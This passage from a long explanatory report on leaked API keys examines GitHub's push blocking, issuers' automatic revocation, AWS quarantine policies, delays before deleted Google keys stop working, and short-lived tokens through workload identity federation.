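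The 15 seconds apply only to confirming receipt. Under the agreement, the issuer may check the key, revoke or restrict it, and notify its owner, but doesn't have to revoke anything. GitHub's guide for new partners lists revocation among the steps for joining but leaves the details "up to you". It recommends treating every reported key as compromised. Issuers don't have to tell GitHub how quickly they respond, which is probably one reason so few response times are public.

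### How many leaks push blocking prevents

Push blocking seems to stop roughly half the leaks it targets. According to Linuxiac, Truffle Security's September 2026 scan of GitHub showed that the rate at which recognised types of credential reached public code fell by about 53% in the 12 months around the change.

The block may not explain the whole fall. The scan counted credentials that still worked in July 2026, so if Truffle Security calculated the rate from those, the fall also reflects keys that became public and were then revoked. Google Cloud started automatically disabling leaked service account keys in June 2024, less than four months after GitHub changed its default. Those keys are the largest group of recognised credentials in the scan, so Google's change may have caused some of the fall. A smaller bias understates the fall, because keys leaked after GitHub's change had less time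 to stop working.

Truffle Security also found 199,843 live credentials in files last changed after blocking became the default, 37% of all the live credentials in its scan. About 282,000 of the live credentials (51.8%) were of types that GitHub doesn't block by default, and these could account for most of the later leaks. In other cases, developers presumably overrode the block. Some keys may have avoided the check on public pushes because they were in private repositories that their owners later made public. The count presumably also includes some older leaks in files that somebody has since edited.

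The overall rate of leaks did not fall. Truffle Security found 11.09 live credentials per million files for 2023 and 11.62 for the first seven months of 2025. If recognised types had made up half of the leaks in 2023, halving them should have reduced the rate to about 8.3. The actual rate was higher partly because the 2025 keys had two fewer years to stop working, and probably also because leaks of unrecognised types have grown. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024, and found that keys from newer AI companies were much more likely to get past the block.

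### Why database logins and Google keys get through

A *connection string* is a line of text that a program uses to log in to a database. It usually contains the server's address, a username and a password. The owner chooses the password, so it has no prefix or checksum for a scanner to recognise. Manuals and sample projects also contain many connection strings with invented passwords, and a scanner that blocked all of them would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

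GitHub treats connection strings and private keys as *generic patterns*, which it blocks only if an organisation turns the feature on. The 51,067 live MongoDB logins in the scan were of this kind. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2025* (2025) found no effect of push protection on leaks of MongoDB or MySQL logins. Generic credentials made up 58% of all the leaks GitGuardian detected.

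If a connection string leaks for a PostgreSQL database that a company runs itself, no outside issuer can cancel the password, so GitHub has nobody to report it to. That probably helps explain why 88% of the PostgreSQL logins and 75% of the MySQL logins (1,806 of 2,421) in the scan still worked.

GitHub can recognise Google API keys by their format but doesn't block them, because map keys, which are meant to be public, have the same format as Gemini keys. Google's newer authorization keys for Gemini have a different format, so GitHub could in principle block those and still let map keys through.

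GitHub is also using AI to find passwords hidden in source code, according to *GitHub AI Detects Passwords Hidden in Source Code* (Ticong, 2026). This could help with passwords that have no fixed pattern, but the owner still has to change any password that has already become public.

### Issuers that disable leaked keys

Several issuers revoke a leaked key without asking its owner. DigitalOcean, which rents out servers, joined GitHub's programme in 2022, and GitHub (2022) announced that DigitalOcean would revoke valid keys and email the user. Paddle has revoked leaked keys automatically since November 2025, according to its *Automatic detection and disabling of exposed API keys* (2025). OpenAI tells customers that it disables a key "immediately" after detecting it on the public internet or inside an app in an app store.

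Published response times are rare. When OpenAI, Adobe and RubyGems (which distributes Ruby software) joined the programme, GitHub (2021) reported that finding a key, disabling it and notifying the owner together took "just a few seconds".

This can be true even though 58.5% of the leaked OpenAI keys in GitGuardian's 2023 data still worked after five days. GitGuardian followed only keys that worked when it first tested them, so it would have left out any that OpenAI had already disabled. OpenAI may have cancelled some keys within seconds and missed others altogether. If so, the share of leaked keys that the process catches matters more than its speed, and none of these companies publishes that share.

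| Issuer | What it does with a key leaked in public | Published response time |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | revokes its own tokens | none |
| OpenAI | disables the key | "immediately"; a few seconds in 2021 |
| Adobe, RubyGems | disable the key and notify the owner | a few seconds in 2021 |
| DigitalOcean | revokes the key and emails the owner | none |
| Paddle | revokes the key | none |
| Google Cloud (service account keys) | disables the key unless the customer has opted out | none |
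| AWS | restricts the key and notifies the owner | none |
| Postman (tools for testing APIs) | notifies the owner, when GitLab reports the key | none |

Truffle Security attributes much of the difference in survival between types of credential to automatic revocation. In its scan, only 260 of 73,048 GitHub tokens and 15 of 30,437 Hugging Face tokens still worked. Other causes probably contributed, such as GitHub's removal of tokens that nobody has used for a year. But owners acting alone are unlikely to have cancelled more than 99% of either type, given how few respond to warnings elsewhere.

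### Google Cloud's change of default

Google Cloud used to leave it to customers to act on leaked keys. When it tried to contact project owners about them, the owners took no corrective action in 42% of incidents, according to early 2023 figures cited in Google Cloud's *Want your cloud to be more secure?*.

Google then changed the default, which Liu and Martucci (2024) had announced a month earlier in *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*. Since 16 June 2024, Google has disabled service account keys it finds in public repositories and notified the project's owners and security contacts. The change applies to both existing and new customers. An organisation can opt out with the WAIT_FOR_ABUSE setting, which keeps a leaked key working unless somebody uses it in a way that harms Google Cloud. Under that setting, Google might never disable a key that a thief used to quietly copy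 a customer's files.

Truffle Security nevertheless found 69,041 working service account credentials on GitHub two years after the change. Liu and Martucci describe the rule as applying to newly detected leaks, so Google may not have disabled keys it had found earlier. Other keys may belong to organisations that opted out, or Google may never have detected them.

### How AWS restricts a leaked key

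AWS leaves a leaked key active but attaches a *quarantine policy* to the user it belongs to, opens a support case and emails the account's security contact. AWS says this reduces the risk without "entirely disabling the exposed key" and disrupting the customer's programs.

The policy blocks the user from about a hundred actions, even if other settings allow them. In the version that AWS last edited in March 2026, these include starting servers, creating users or keys, reading files in AWS's S3 storage and running AI models through its Bedrock service. The user can still do anything else they could do before.

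The quarantine can still break a working program. A website that uses the leaked key to fetch product photos from S3 would stop showing them, while a program that only writes files there might keep working. The quarantined user also cannot delete or deactivate access keys. This prevents a thief from deleting the owner's other keys, but the owner has to log in as a different user to cancel the leaked one.

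A quarantined key still passes GetCallerIdentity, the test that scanners usually run, because the quarantine policy doesn't block that request. Scans therefore count the key as live, although it can do less. In its August 2026 study, Truffle Security found the quarantine policy on 929 of 7,590 leaked user keys that still worked (12%). Of these, 112 carried a version of the policy that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so AWS must have flagged them more than two and a half years before the test, and nobody had cancelled them.

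The true share of quarantined keys may be much higher than 12%. Truffle Security tried to read the policies attached to each user, but only 1,157 of the 7,590 users had permission to list them. If it had no other way to detect a quarantine, it would have missed any quarantines among the other 6,433 users.

*Root keys* are a bigger gap. A root key gives full control of an AWS account, including the power to close it. The quarantine policy works by narrowing a user's permissions, but Truffle Security notes that nobody can narrow a root key's, so the policy presumably can't protect an account whose root key has leaked. Of the 64,024 leaked AWS keys in the study, 10,625 (about one in six) were root keys.

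Corey Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs, argues that an attacker can still do serious and sometimes permanent damage with a quarantined key. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports his criticism and notes that he based it on the text of the policy and did not demonstrate an attack. His general point still follows from the design, because AWS has hundreds of services and a list of forbidden actions blocks only the misuse that AWS anticipated.

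### The argument over automatic revocation

The main argument for automatic revocation is speed, because an owner who reads a warning the next morning may be too late. A writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that tracks attacks on the internet, posted AWS keys to GitHub as bait and got the first alerts of attempts to use them within minutes. Almost all the attempts came from a single company, so most were probably not made by thieves, but a thief could have found the keys just as quickly.

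Automatic revocation also works when the owner never reads the warning, as is usual with a forgotten key. In the studies where researchers warned owners and later checked the credentials again, more than half still worked about five months after the warning.

However, automatic revocation can cause outages, because an issuer cannot tell from a key what depends on it. Google Cloud advises customers to avoid an outage by revoking a credential only after its replacement is in place. With automatic revocation, the key is disabled first, and a program that needs it fails until its owner finds out why and installs a new one. Liu and Martucci acknowledge that disabling leaked keys could affect customers' production systems, and give this as the reason for letting customers opt out.

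In a thread on OpenAI's customer forum, *Service Account API keys Disappearing*, one customer reported that keys repeatedly vanished from the account, causing live services to fail. The customer said the keys had never been public and were stored only in Google Cloud's system for secrets. A second customer reported losing every key in an account, old and new. The first argued that OpenAI should let owners choose between immediate revocation, a notification and manual confirmation.

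Nobody in the thread established why the keys had vanished. One participant suggested that someone with an administrator's key was deleting them. Another proposed creating three keys and using only one. If only that key vanished, it was probably leaking somewhere. Customers' audit logs might have settled the matter, but a fault at OpenAI had left entries missing from them at the time. The complaints are therefore evidence of how losing a key affects a business, but they don't show that OpenAI mistakenly revoked keys that had never leaked.

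Automatic revocation does no harm if no program uses the key, and many leaked AWS keys seem to be almost unused, judging by how little their accounts spend. If a program does depend on the key, the outage may be expensive, but it will probably alert somebody who can fix it, which an email to a former employee will not do.

Google's arrangement handles both situations reasonably well. A customer who runs something critical and watches for warnings can opt out in advance, while customers who have never considered the question are protected by default. Its weakness is that the opt-out can cover a whole organisation. A hospital might opt out to keep one vital system running and, unless it makes exceptions, also leave every forgotten key its staff ever leaked working.

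### Leaks that GitHub doesn't report

Most of this system applies only to public material on GitHub. In a private repository, GitHub looks for keys only if an administrator has enabled scanning, and it then alerts the administrators and the person who committed the key. It normally doesn't notify the issuer. That makes sense while only trusted colleagues can read the code, but a contractor or a thief who copies the repository may still get the key. GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024) describes a feature that lets users report a GitHub token found in their code, which GitHub then revokes as if it had leaked in public. GitHub advises users to consider replacing the token before reporting it, so that nothing breaks.

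GitHub reports AWS keys and other two-part credentials only if both parts are in the same file. This avoids many false alarms, but if a developer publishes the access key ID in one file and the secret key in another, GitHub won't report them, and anyone who reads both files can use the credential.

Other code-hosting sites have smaller systems. GitLab's *Automatic response to leaked secrets* describes a feature that immediately revokes GitLab's own personal access tokens and reports certain keys to three outside issuers: AWS, Google Cloud and Postman. The feature is available only in GitLab's most expensive edition. GitHub's programme includes hundreds of issuers. This difference may partly explain why AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab and Bitbucket.

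GitHub scans code and npm packages, but not messages in a company's chat service, container images on Docker Hub or datasets on Hugging Face. Some issuers search more widely themselves. AWS says it monitors several public sources, and OpenAI's checks include apps in app stores. Researchers also report the keys they find. After scanning Hugging Face datasets, Ayrey publicly asked issuers to work with his company to get exposed keys revoked.

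Truffle Security found 43% of the leaked AWS keys in its data more than once, across repositories, datasets and container images. When an issuer disables a key that GitHub reported, it can therefore also make copies useless in places GitHub never sees. A key leaked only in a container image stays live until its owner notices, or until the issuer or a researcher happens to look there.

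## The delay between deleting a key and its ceasing to work

A service may keep accepting a key after its owner or issuer cancels it. In tests, this propagation delay has lasted from a few seconds to nearly 23 minutes, depending on the type of key. Temporary tokens obtained with the key before its deletion can work for hours longer.

### Why some servers still accept a deleted key

A large online service runs on thousands of servers in many data centres. If every server had to check keys against one central database, each request would take longer, and a fault in the database could stop the whole service. Servers therefore usually keep their own copies of the list of valid keys and update them from time to time. Deleting a key changes the central record first. The copies are updated at different times, so some servers may still accept the key after others have begun to reject it. Engineers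 call such a system *eventually consistent* because all the copies will match in the end.

Suppose every server refreshes its copy every ten minutes, each at a different time. Five minutes after the deletion, about half of the servers refuse the key and the rest still accept it, so the same request may fail and then succeed a second later. A single refusal is therefore poor evidence that the key has stopped working everywhere. When only 5% of the servers still accept it, an owner must send 59 requests to random servers to have a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

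Changes to permissions spread in the same way. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* estimates that an edited access policy typically takes effect in two minutes but may take seven or more. Changes to group membership typically take several minutes but may take hours. Removing someone from a group, as an owner would do to revoke their access, generally takes longer than adding someone.

### Aikido's test of Google API keys

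*Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports an experiment by the security company Aikido. Ten times over two days, researchers created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes. The shortest delay was nearly 8 minutes, the longest nearly 23, and the median around 16. The researchers repeated some of the checks a few weeks later to rule out a temporary network problem as the cause.

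The share of requests that succeeded didn't fall steadily. One minute after deletion, it was 79% in one trial and 5% in another. Leon said that over 90% of requests succeeded in some minutes and fewer than 1% in others (Johnson, 2026, *Threat hunters find Google API keys still usable 23 minutes after deletion*).

The longest possible delay is probably more than 23 minutes. If other deletions behave like the ten tested, the next one has a 1 in 11 chance of taking longer than any of them. The researchers also kept their request rate low to avoid burdening Google's systems, so they may have missed a few servers that accepted the key for longer.

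The researchers ran the first ten trials from a home internet connection on the East Coast of the United States. In five more trials, they sent requests with the same deleted key from rented machines in three Google Cloud regions at once. In the first minute of the first of these five trials, 82% of requests from the eastern US succeeded, compared with 60% from western Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia. Over the whole delay, the median success rate was about 49% for the American and European machines and 22% for the Asian one.

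Surprisingly, the deletion didn't take longest to reach the most distant region. Leon can't explain the pattern from outside Google, and he points out that a machine in Singapore doesn't necessarily send its requests to servers in Singapore. The pattern could come from differences in how Google routes requests or stores copies.

The delay depended on the type of key rather than the service it opened. Google API keys had similar delays whether they were for Gemini, Maps or BigQuery, a data analysis service. Google's newer type of Gemini key stopped working about one minute after deletion, and service account keys stopped after about five seconds. Another researcher had found a delay of about four seconds for AWS access keys.

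Leon takes the faster Google keys as a sign that Google could also speed up the old type. They show that a service of Google's size can avoid a 16-minute delay, but not how hard it would be to change a key type that so many existing programs and services rely on.

The delay is also a problem for companies that create a separate key for each job and delete it afterwards to limit how long a stolen key is useful. A key for a five-minute job could keep working for almost half an hour.

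### What the owner can see during the delay

When an owner deletes a Google API key, the key disappears from the list and the owner sees a message that it "can no longer be used to make API requests". The owner cannot speed up the deletion or confirm that it has finished.

Google provides a graph of requests for each key, and successful requests with a deleted key still appear there. But Google groups refused requests made with any deleted key under a single label, "apikey:UNKNOWN", so the owner can't tell whether a thief is still trying the leaked key or an old program is trying a different one. Leon suspects that Google still links deleted keys to their project because owners can restore them. Owners have 30 days to do so, according to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*.

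Leon advises treating deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching the graph throughout. That is seven minutes longer than the longest delay in ten trials, but Google does not guarantee that a key will stop working within that time.

Deleting the key is still the right first step. Yankulin, who works for Google, gives the same advice in *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, comparing deletion to dealing with a compromised credit card. Yankulin adds that an owner can restore the key if it was a false alarm, but doesn't mention that a deleted key may keep working for a while.

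### Google's response

Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". As Leon understood it, Google considered the delay a known property of the system and not a security issue. On 22 May 2026, the day after the findings became public, Google reopened the report and classified it as P0, its label for the most urgent bugs.

Google doesn't appear to have announced a fix since then, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test. In late November 2026, Google Cloud's instructions for dealing with a compromised API key still ended with deleting it and mentioned no delay. Google may have removed the delay, or it may still not have documented it. Until somebody measures it again, owners should assume that the delay remains.

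Google's move to the newer key type for Gemini should shorten the delay, even if deleted keys of the old type still take as long to stop working as before. The move doesn't help owners of old keys for Maps and other services.

*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes a standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying" within 60 seconds of its discovery. With a 16-minute delay, an issuer could meet the "dying" part by deleting the key in the first minute, but a thief might be able to use it for another quarter of an hour.

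### Tokens that outlast the key

Some keys are used mainly to obtain other credentials. For example, a program can exchange a Google service account key for an *access token*, a temporary credential that it sends with its requests. Google Cloud's command-line tool stores the key and periodically uses it to request a new token.

Google Cloud's *Method*, the technical reference for the delete command, states that deleting a service account key prevents new tokens but doesn't cancel existing ones. The deletion instructions in Google Cloud's *Create and delete service account keys* don't mention this, so an owner who follows them may think all access has ended.

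Aikido measured a five-second delay before Google refused a deleted service account key, but tokens already obtained with the key can work for longer. If an owner deletes a key at 10:00:00, Google refuses it from 10:00:05, yet somebody who used it to get a one-hour token at 9:59 can keep using the token until 10:59. Access then lasts much longer than with an ordinary Google API key, even though Google refuses a deleted service account key far sooner than a deleted API key.

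These tokens last up to 60 minutes by default and up to 12 hours if the customer has chosen a longer limit. Google Cloud can't revoke a service account's tokens individually. It gives the owner three ways to block them:

- disable the service account, which also cuts off every legitimate program that uses it;
- apply a policy that denies the account access to sensitive services, while the owner investigates;
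- delete the account.

An owner who disables the account should wait at least 60 minutes before enabling it again, or longer if the customer has extended the limit. Otherwise a stolen token that hasn't expired would start working again. Tokens for a person's account are easier to deal with because the owner or an administrator can revoke them directly.

AWS's temporary credentials can last even longer. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives a range of 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that nobody can revoke them once issued, but that AWS checks their permissions at every request. The owner can therefore remove all of a valid credential's permissions, though the change may take a few minutes to take effect.

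Removing all permissions also stops the owner's programs. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a more selective method: denying every request that uses a credential issued before a chosen time. Legitimate programs then need new credentials. AWS's command-line tool keeps old credentials until they expire, so its users may have to delete the stored copies before it works again.

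The cut-off is useful only if the owner has already disabled the exposed key. Otherwise, anyone with the key could obtain another temporary credential after the chosen time. In AWS's instructions for exposed keys, disabling the key comes before dealing with the temporary credentials.

Root users are again an exception. Nobody can change the permissions of temporary credentials created while signed in as the root user, so AWS recommends not creating any that way.

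### Checking a central list or accepting a signed token

Issuers use tokens they can't easily revoke because servers can check them without looking up a record at every request. A *signed token* contains the information a server needs: whose it is, what it permits and when it expires. The issuer adds a digital signature, a string calculated from this information with a private key that only the issuer holds. Any server can verify the signature with the matching public key. If a thief changes the expiry date, the signature no longer matches and the server refuses the token.

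A program that makes 50 requests a second sends 180,000 in an hour. With a one-hour token, the issuer checks the underlying key only once in that time. The servers check the requests themselves, so they can keep working even if the central database is down.

The token does not change when the owner deletes the key, so a server that checks only the token's signature and expiry date will accept it until it expires.

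| | Central list at every request | Local copies of the list | Signed token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server checks | the issuer's current record | its own latest copy | the signature and end date |
| Longest delay after revocation | almost none | until the last copy updates | until the token expires |
| If the central database fails | the service has to refuse requests or skip the check | existing keys keep working | existing tokens keep working |

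In both faster designs, the issuer can shorten the delay by doing more work. Refreshing the copies twice as often roughly halves the delay but doubles the number of updates. Halving a token's lifetime doubles the number of renewals, and programs will fail sooner if the system that issues tokens breaks down.

Issuers can also combine the designs, for example by accepting signed tokens but giving every server a list of cancelled ones. This list stays much shorter than a list of all valid tokens, because the issuer can remove each entry as soon as the token would have expired anyway. AWS's cut-off time needs even less data, since one rule covers every credential issued before that time. Both methods still have a propagation delay, because the list or rule has to reach all the servers.

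Signed tokens suit a service that can tolerate an hour of unwanted access, such as one that displays weather forecasts. For a system that transfers money, checking the current record is probably worth the extra time and cost.

### Minutes for the system, years for the owner

Propagation is usually a tiny part of the time for which a leaked key works.

| What has to happen | How long it took or can take |
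|---|---|
| AWS stops accepting a deleted access key | about 4 seconds |
| Google stops accepting a deleted service account key | about 5 seconds |
| Google stops accepting a deleted newer Gemini key | about 1 minute |
| Google stops accepting a deleted older API key | 8 to 23 minutes |
| A Google service account token expires | up to 60 minutes by default, at most 12 hours |
| An AWS temporary credential expires | 15 minutes to 36 hours |
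| The owner of the leaked CDC-related key revokes it | about 17 months after the leak |
| Owners revoke the live credentials in the GitHub scan | not yet, after a median of 3.1 years |

If a key has been public for 31 days when its owner deletes it, another 23 minutes adds about 0.05% to its exposure time. The median credential in the GitHub scan had already been public for about 71,000 times as long as Google's longest delay.

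The delay matters far more when a thief is using the key at the time. The developer who reported $82,000 in Gemini charges within 48 hours was charged an average of about $28 a minute, so 23 more minutes at that rate would have cost around $650. Other developers told Johnson that their bills reached five figures within minutes and rose by thousands of dollars while they were trying to shut off access. Google later refunded a total of $154,000 in three such cases.

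Google's spending caps might not have limited the damage. If usage jumped, Google could automatically raise the cap from $250 to $100,000 for anyone who had been a customer for more than 30 days and had spent over $1,000 in total. A refund also can't undo the theft of files, which may take only a few successful requests.

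## Short-lived tokens in place of stored keys

A stored key can leak even if the program uses it only to obtain temporary tokens. *Workload identity federation* removes the stored key. The platform that runs a program (the "workload") signs a statement of the program's identity. The program sends that statement to another company's service, which accepts it and returns a token that expires within minutes or hours.

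### How a GitHub job gets access to OpenAI

GitHub Actions runs jobs, such as testing or publishing code, for a repository's owner. Suppose a company has a job that uses an OpenAI model to write release notes whenever the main version of its code changes. Normally the company would create an OpenAI key and store it in GitHub's settings, and GitHub would pass it to the job on every run. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* describes how the job can use the model without a stored key.

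An administrator first tells OpenAI to trust identity tokens signed by GitHub, then adds a *mapping*, a rule for which jobs may act as which OpenAI service account. On each run:

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token, which GitHub gives only to jobs whose settings include permission to request one.
2. GitHub writes a token describing the job and signs it with a private key.
3. The job sends the token to OpenAI and names the service account it wants to use.
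4. OpenAI checks the signature with GitHub's public key, makes sure the token hasn't expired, and compares its fields with the mapping.
5. If everything matches, OpenAI returns an access token, which the job sends with its requests as it would have sent a key.

The identity token contains these fields, among others:

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | who signed the token | GitHub's token service |
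| aud (audience) | which service the token is for | OpenAI's API |
| sub (subject) | the job's identity in one string | repo:my-org/my-repo:environment:production |
| repository | the project the job belongs to | my-org/my-repo |
| ref | the branch or version that started the job | refs/heads/main |
| workflow_ref | the file that defines the job, and its branch | deploy.yml on the main branch |
| iat and exp | when the token was issued and when it expires | five minutes apart |

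The audience field keeps a service that receives the job's token from using it at another service. If the job sent the same token to OpenAI and to a small analytics company, anyone at the analytics company could forward it to OpenAI and pose as the job. According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, the default audience is the address of the repository's owner, which would be the same for every recipient. OpenAI's instructions therefore have the job request a specific audience.

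In OpenAI's sample mapping for an important job, the issuer, audience, repository, branch and workflow file must all match. A mapping that checked only the repository's owner would let every project in the company obtain tokens, including an intern's test project. OpenAI also recommends matching the workflow's file path instead of its name, because two files can share a name.

The company still stores three settings in GitHub: the audience, the trusted provider's identifier, and the service account's identifier. None of them is secret. A thief who copied all three would still need GitHub to sign a token for the right job.

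### Token lifetimes and renewal

GitHub's identity tokens last about five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions*. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* says that an access token lasts at most one hour and never expires after the identity token does. The release-notes job would therefore get an OpenAI token lasting about five minutes at most. To get the full hour, a program needs a platform whose identity tokens last at least that long.

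Other services exchange the same five-minute identity token for access tokens with different lifetimes. Under Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, an administrator can choose a lifetime from 60 seconds to 24 hours, with a default of one hour, but the access token can't last more than twice the time left on the identity token. A GitHub job therefore gets ten minutes at most. Spacelift, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, exchanges the five-minute token for one that lasts ten hours, according to its *Why does my GitHub OIDC token expire after 5 minutes* (2026).

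To renew its access, a program repeats the exchange with a valid identity token. GitHub lets a job request new identity tokens for as long as it runs. A job that used OpenAI continuously for an hour would need at least 12 exchanges. Anthropic's software library handles the exchange automatically, first trying two minutes before the old access token expires. If that attempt fails, the library keeps using the old token. If it still has no new one 30 seconds before the old token expires, it reports an error.

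Anthropic normally accepts an identity token with a serial number only once, according to its *WIF reference*. A thief who finds a used token in a log can't exchange it, even within its five-minute lifetime. The same check also stops a legitimate program from reusing one.

### Who offers keyless access

The large cloud platforms were the first to support short-lived tokens in place of stored keys. GitHub's guide *OpenID Connect*, which covers connecting jobs to AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, still shows a sample token from September 2021.

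Sites that distribute software packages adopted the idea as *trusted publishing*. A developer tells the site which repository and workflow may publish a package, and the site accepts new versions from that workflow without a stored token. According to EuroPython's *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026), this began at the Python Package Index (PyPI) in 2023, and npm, crates.io and RubyGems followed. npm made it generally available on 31 July 2025 for jobs on GitHub Actions and GitLab (GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025).

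OpenAI released workload identity federation on 26 May 2026, and Anthropic made its version generally available on 17 June, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Both companies still accept ordinary API keys, so customers can switch one program at a time or keep using keys.

### How many organisations have switched

Datadog examined how its customers' GitHub Actions jobs logged in to the three large cloud platforms in September 2026. "Keyless" in the table means the kind of federation described above.

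| Platform | Only keyless | Keyless and stored keys | Only stored keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

Stored keys were therefore still in use at 46% of the organisations on AWS, 78% on Google Cloud and 95% on Azure. The share using only keyless access to AWS rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. These figures count organisations, so a company with 200 keyless jobs and one stored key counts as using both. They cover only Datadog's customers, who pay for a monitoring product and may manage their credentials better than most.

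Trusted publishing has also grown quickly from a low base. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) counted over 19,000 PyPI projects registered for it by November 2024. PyPI (2025) reported over 50,000 by the end of 2025, but these projects accounted for just over 20% of the year's file uploads. Most of the rest presumably came from people and programs using stored tokens.

Companies still create static keys, especially for AI services. Datadog found long-lived Gemini keys at nearly half of the organisations using Gemini, and Bedrock API keys at 17% of those using Amazon's Bedrock. Azure automatically creates long-lived keys with each of its AI resources, and 97% of organisations leave that setting unchanged, so the keys exist even if every program uses short-lived tokens.

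### How long a copied token stays useful

A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average and an hour at most. Old leaked keys with no expiration date have a half-life, estimated earlier, of at least 7.7 years, about 135,000 times as long as 30 minutes.

| What the thief copies | Average time left | Longest time left |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI token from a GitHub job | at most 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
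| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Spacelift token | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| API key with a 90-day lifetime | 45 days | 90 days |
| API key with no end date | half may still work after 7.7 years | no limit |

Short-lived tokens help most when a leak goes unnoticed for months or years. A token left in public code would stop working within an hour if that were its lifetime, even if its owner never learned of the leak.

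### Whether an hour is short enough

To measure how soon strangers try a leaked key, researchers can plant *honeytokens*, decoy keys that give access to nothing valuable and alert the researchers when used. Two 2026 studies did this with AWS keys, and both recorded the first attempts well within an hour.

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes five days in May on a server set up to look like part of an AI company's system, with decoy keys in its settings files. In six cases, somebody used a key between 30 and 105 seconds after reading it, and in a seventh, after 37 minutes. The speed and the handover between machines suggest that the six fast cases were fully automated. One visitor spent about six minutes testing what a key could reach, first checking the account's identity, then file storage, email and notifications.

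In *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put 75 keys in 75 private GitHub repositories and made each repository public for between one minute and 12 hours. The earliest use came after six minutes, and most first visits came at around eight. Codatus measured from when the key became public, whereas CyberDesserts measured from when somebody read the key, which probably explains much of the difference between their results.

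These times give a rough estimate of the chance that a short-lived token would still work when a thief first tried it, assuming the token leaked at a random moment in its life.

| Time until the first attempt | Five-minute token | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 90% | 99% |
| 105 seconds | 65% | 97% |
| 8 minutes | 0% | 87% |
| 37 minutes | 0% | 38% |
| 17 hours | 0% | 0% |

A one-hour token therefore lasts long enough for automated thieves to use it, and even a five-minute token stops only some of them. Both protect well against later use. CyberDesserts saw strangers still trying one of the keys at least 17 hours after it shut the server down, and 38 of the 139 uses in the Codatus study came after the repository was private again. AWS took between 4.5 and 9 hours to restrict the Codatus keys, so a one-hour token would have expired sooner.

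Someone can use a key without doing damage with it. Of the 139 uses, 134 only checked that the key worked. The other five, all from one machine, explored the account behind the key. Both studies planted keys where thieves are known to look, and the timings cover only keys that somebody tried. CyberDesserts found that 22.2% of the visitors who searched for AWS credential files went on to use a key.

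In a fast attack, what a token can access matters more than whether it lasts ten minutes or sixty. Akeyless, which sells tools for managing secrets, reports that attackers used one stolen npm token to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes. A one-hour token stolen at a random point in its life has a 63% chance of staying valid for another 22 minutes. But a token from trusted publishing would probably have done less harm, because it belongs to a single workflow and couldn't have reached hundreds of unrelated packages.

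### Programs that keep renewing

When a short-lived token expires, anyone who can't get the next one loses access. The program it was issued to can always get another, so federation does little to end a forgotten program's access.

If the forgotten program that copies exchange rates into a spreadsheet every night ran as a GitHub job with federation, GitHub would sign a new identity token each night, and the service would exchange it for an access token. Each access token might last five minutes, but the program would keep its access until somebody stopped the job or removed the rule that grants it access. The same would be true of an AI agent left running.

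The rule normally has no end date. The settings OpenAI lists for a mapping are its name, conditions, description, project, service account and permissions, with no expiry date. Anthropic's rules have a lifetime setting for tokens but none for the rule itself. OpenAI advises customers to remove unused mappings, but the forgotten program uses its mapping every night. Replacing 90-day keys with federation can therefore keep forgotten programs running longer, because they no longer fail when a key expires.

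An administrator can probably add an end date with a workaround. Both companies let a rule use a short formula to test the identity token's fields, including its time of issue. A rule that accepts only tokens issued before 1 January 2027 should refuse every exchange after that. Neither company's guide describes this use, so an administrator would need to test it first.

Renewal also helps thieves who get their own code into the job. Anthropic notes that a GitHub job can request new identity tokens until it finishes, and malicious code inside the job could presumably do the same. If the code came from a software package that the job installs every night, it would get a fresh token every night. Code in the job could also copy a credential used in trusted publishing and use it until it expired, so GitHub's claim that these credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused" seems too strong. Datadog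 describes a series of such attacks in 2026, when a bot spent ten days probing large open-source projects for badly configured GitHub jobs. It ran its own code in most of its targets and took over one repository completely.

If a company deletes its GitHub account, a stranger could later register the same name and create a repository with the old name, whose jobs might satisfy a forgotten rule. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 have permanent ID numbers in the subject field, according to GitHub's *OpenID Connect*, and a new owner wouldn't have the same numbers. But this protects only rules that check the subject, and OpenAI's sample mapping checks the repository's name instead.

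Federation makes it easier to cut off a program's access once somebody decides to. A well-written rule names the repository and workflow file that depend on it, whereas the owner of a leaked key may not know which programs use it. The rule's owner can also stop access in one place. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, disabling a rule blocks new exchanges and revokes the tokens already issued, according to OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference*. Editing the rule's conditions, however, leaves existing tokens valid until they expire.

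### Why many programs still need a stored key

Federation needs a platform that can sign an identity token for the program. GitHub Actions and the large clouds can do this, but a script on an office computer usually has no such platform. OpenAI's API accepts tokens only from the types of identity provider in its setup guides, such as GitHub, Kubernetes and the main cloud platforms, while Anthropic accepts any provider that follows the OpenID Connect standard. A company could run its own provider, but it would then have to protect the signing key, and anyone who stole that key could impersonate all its programs.

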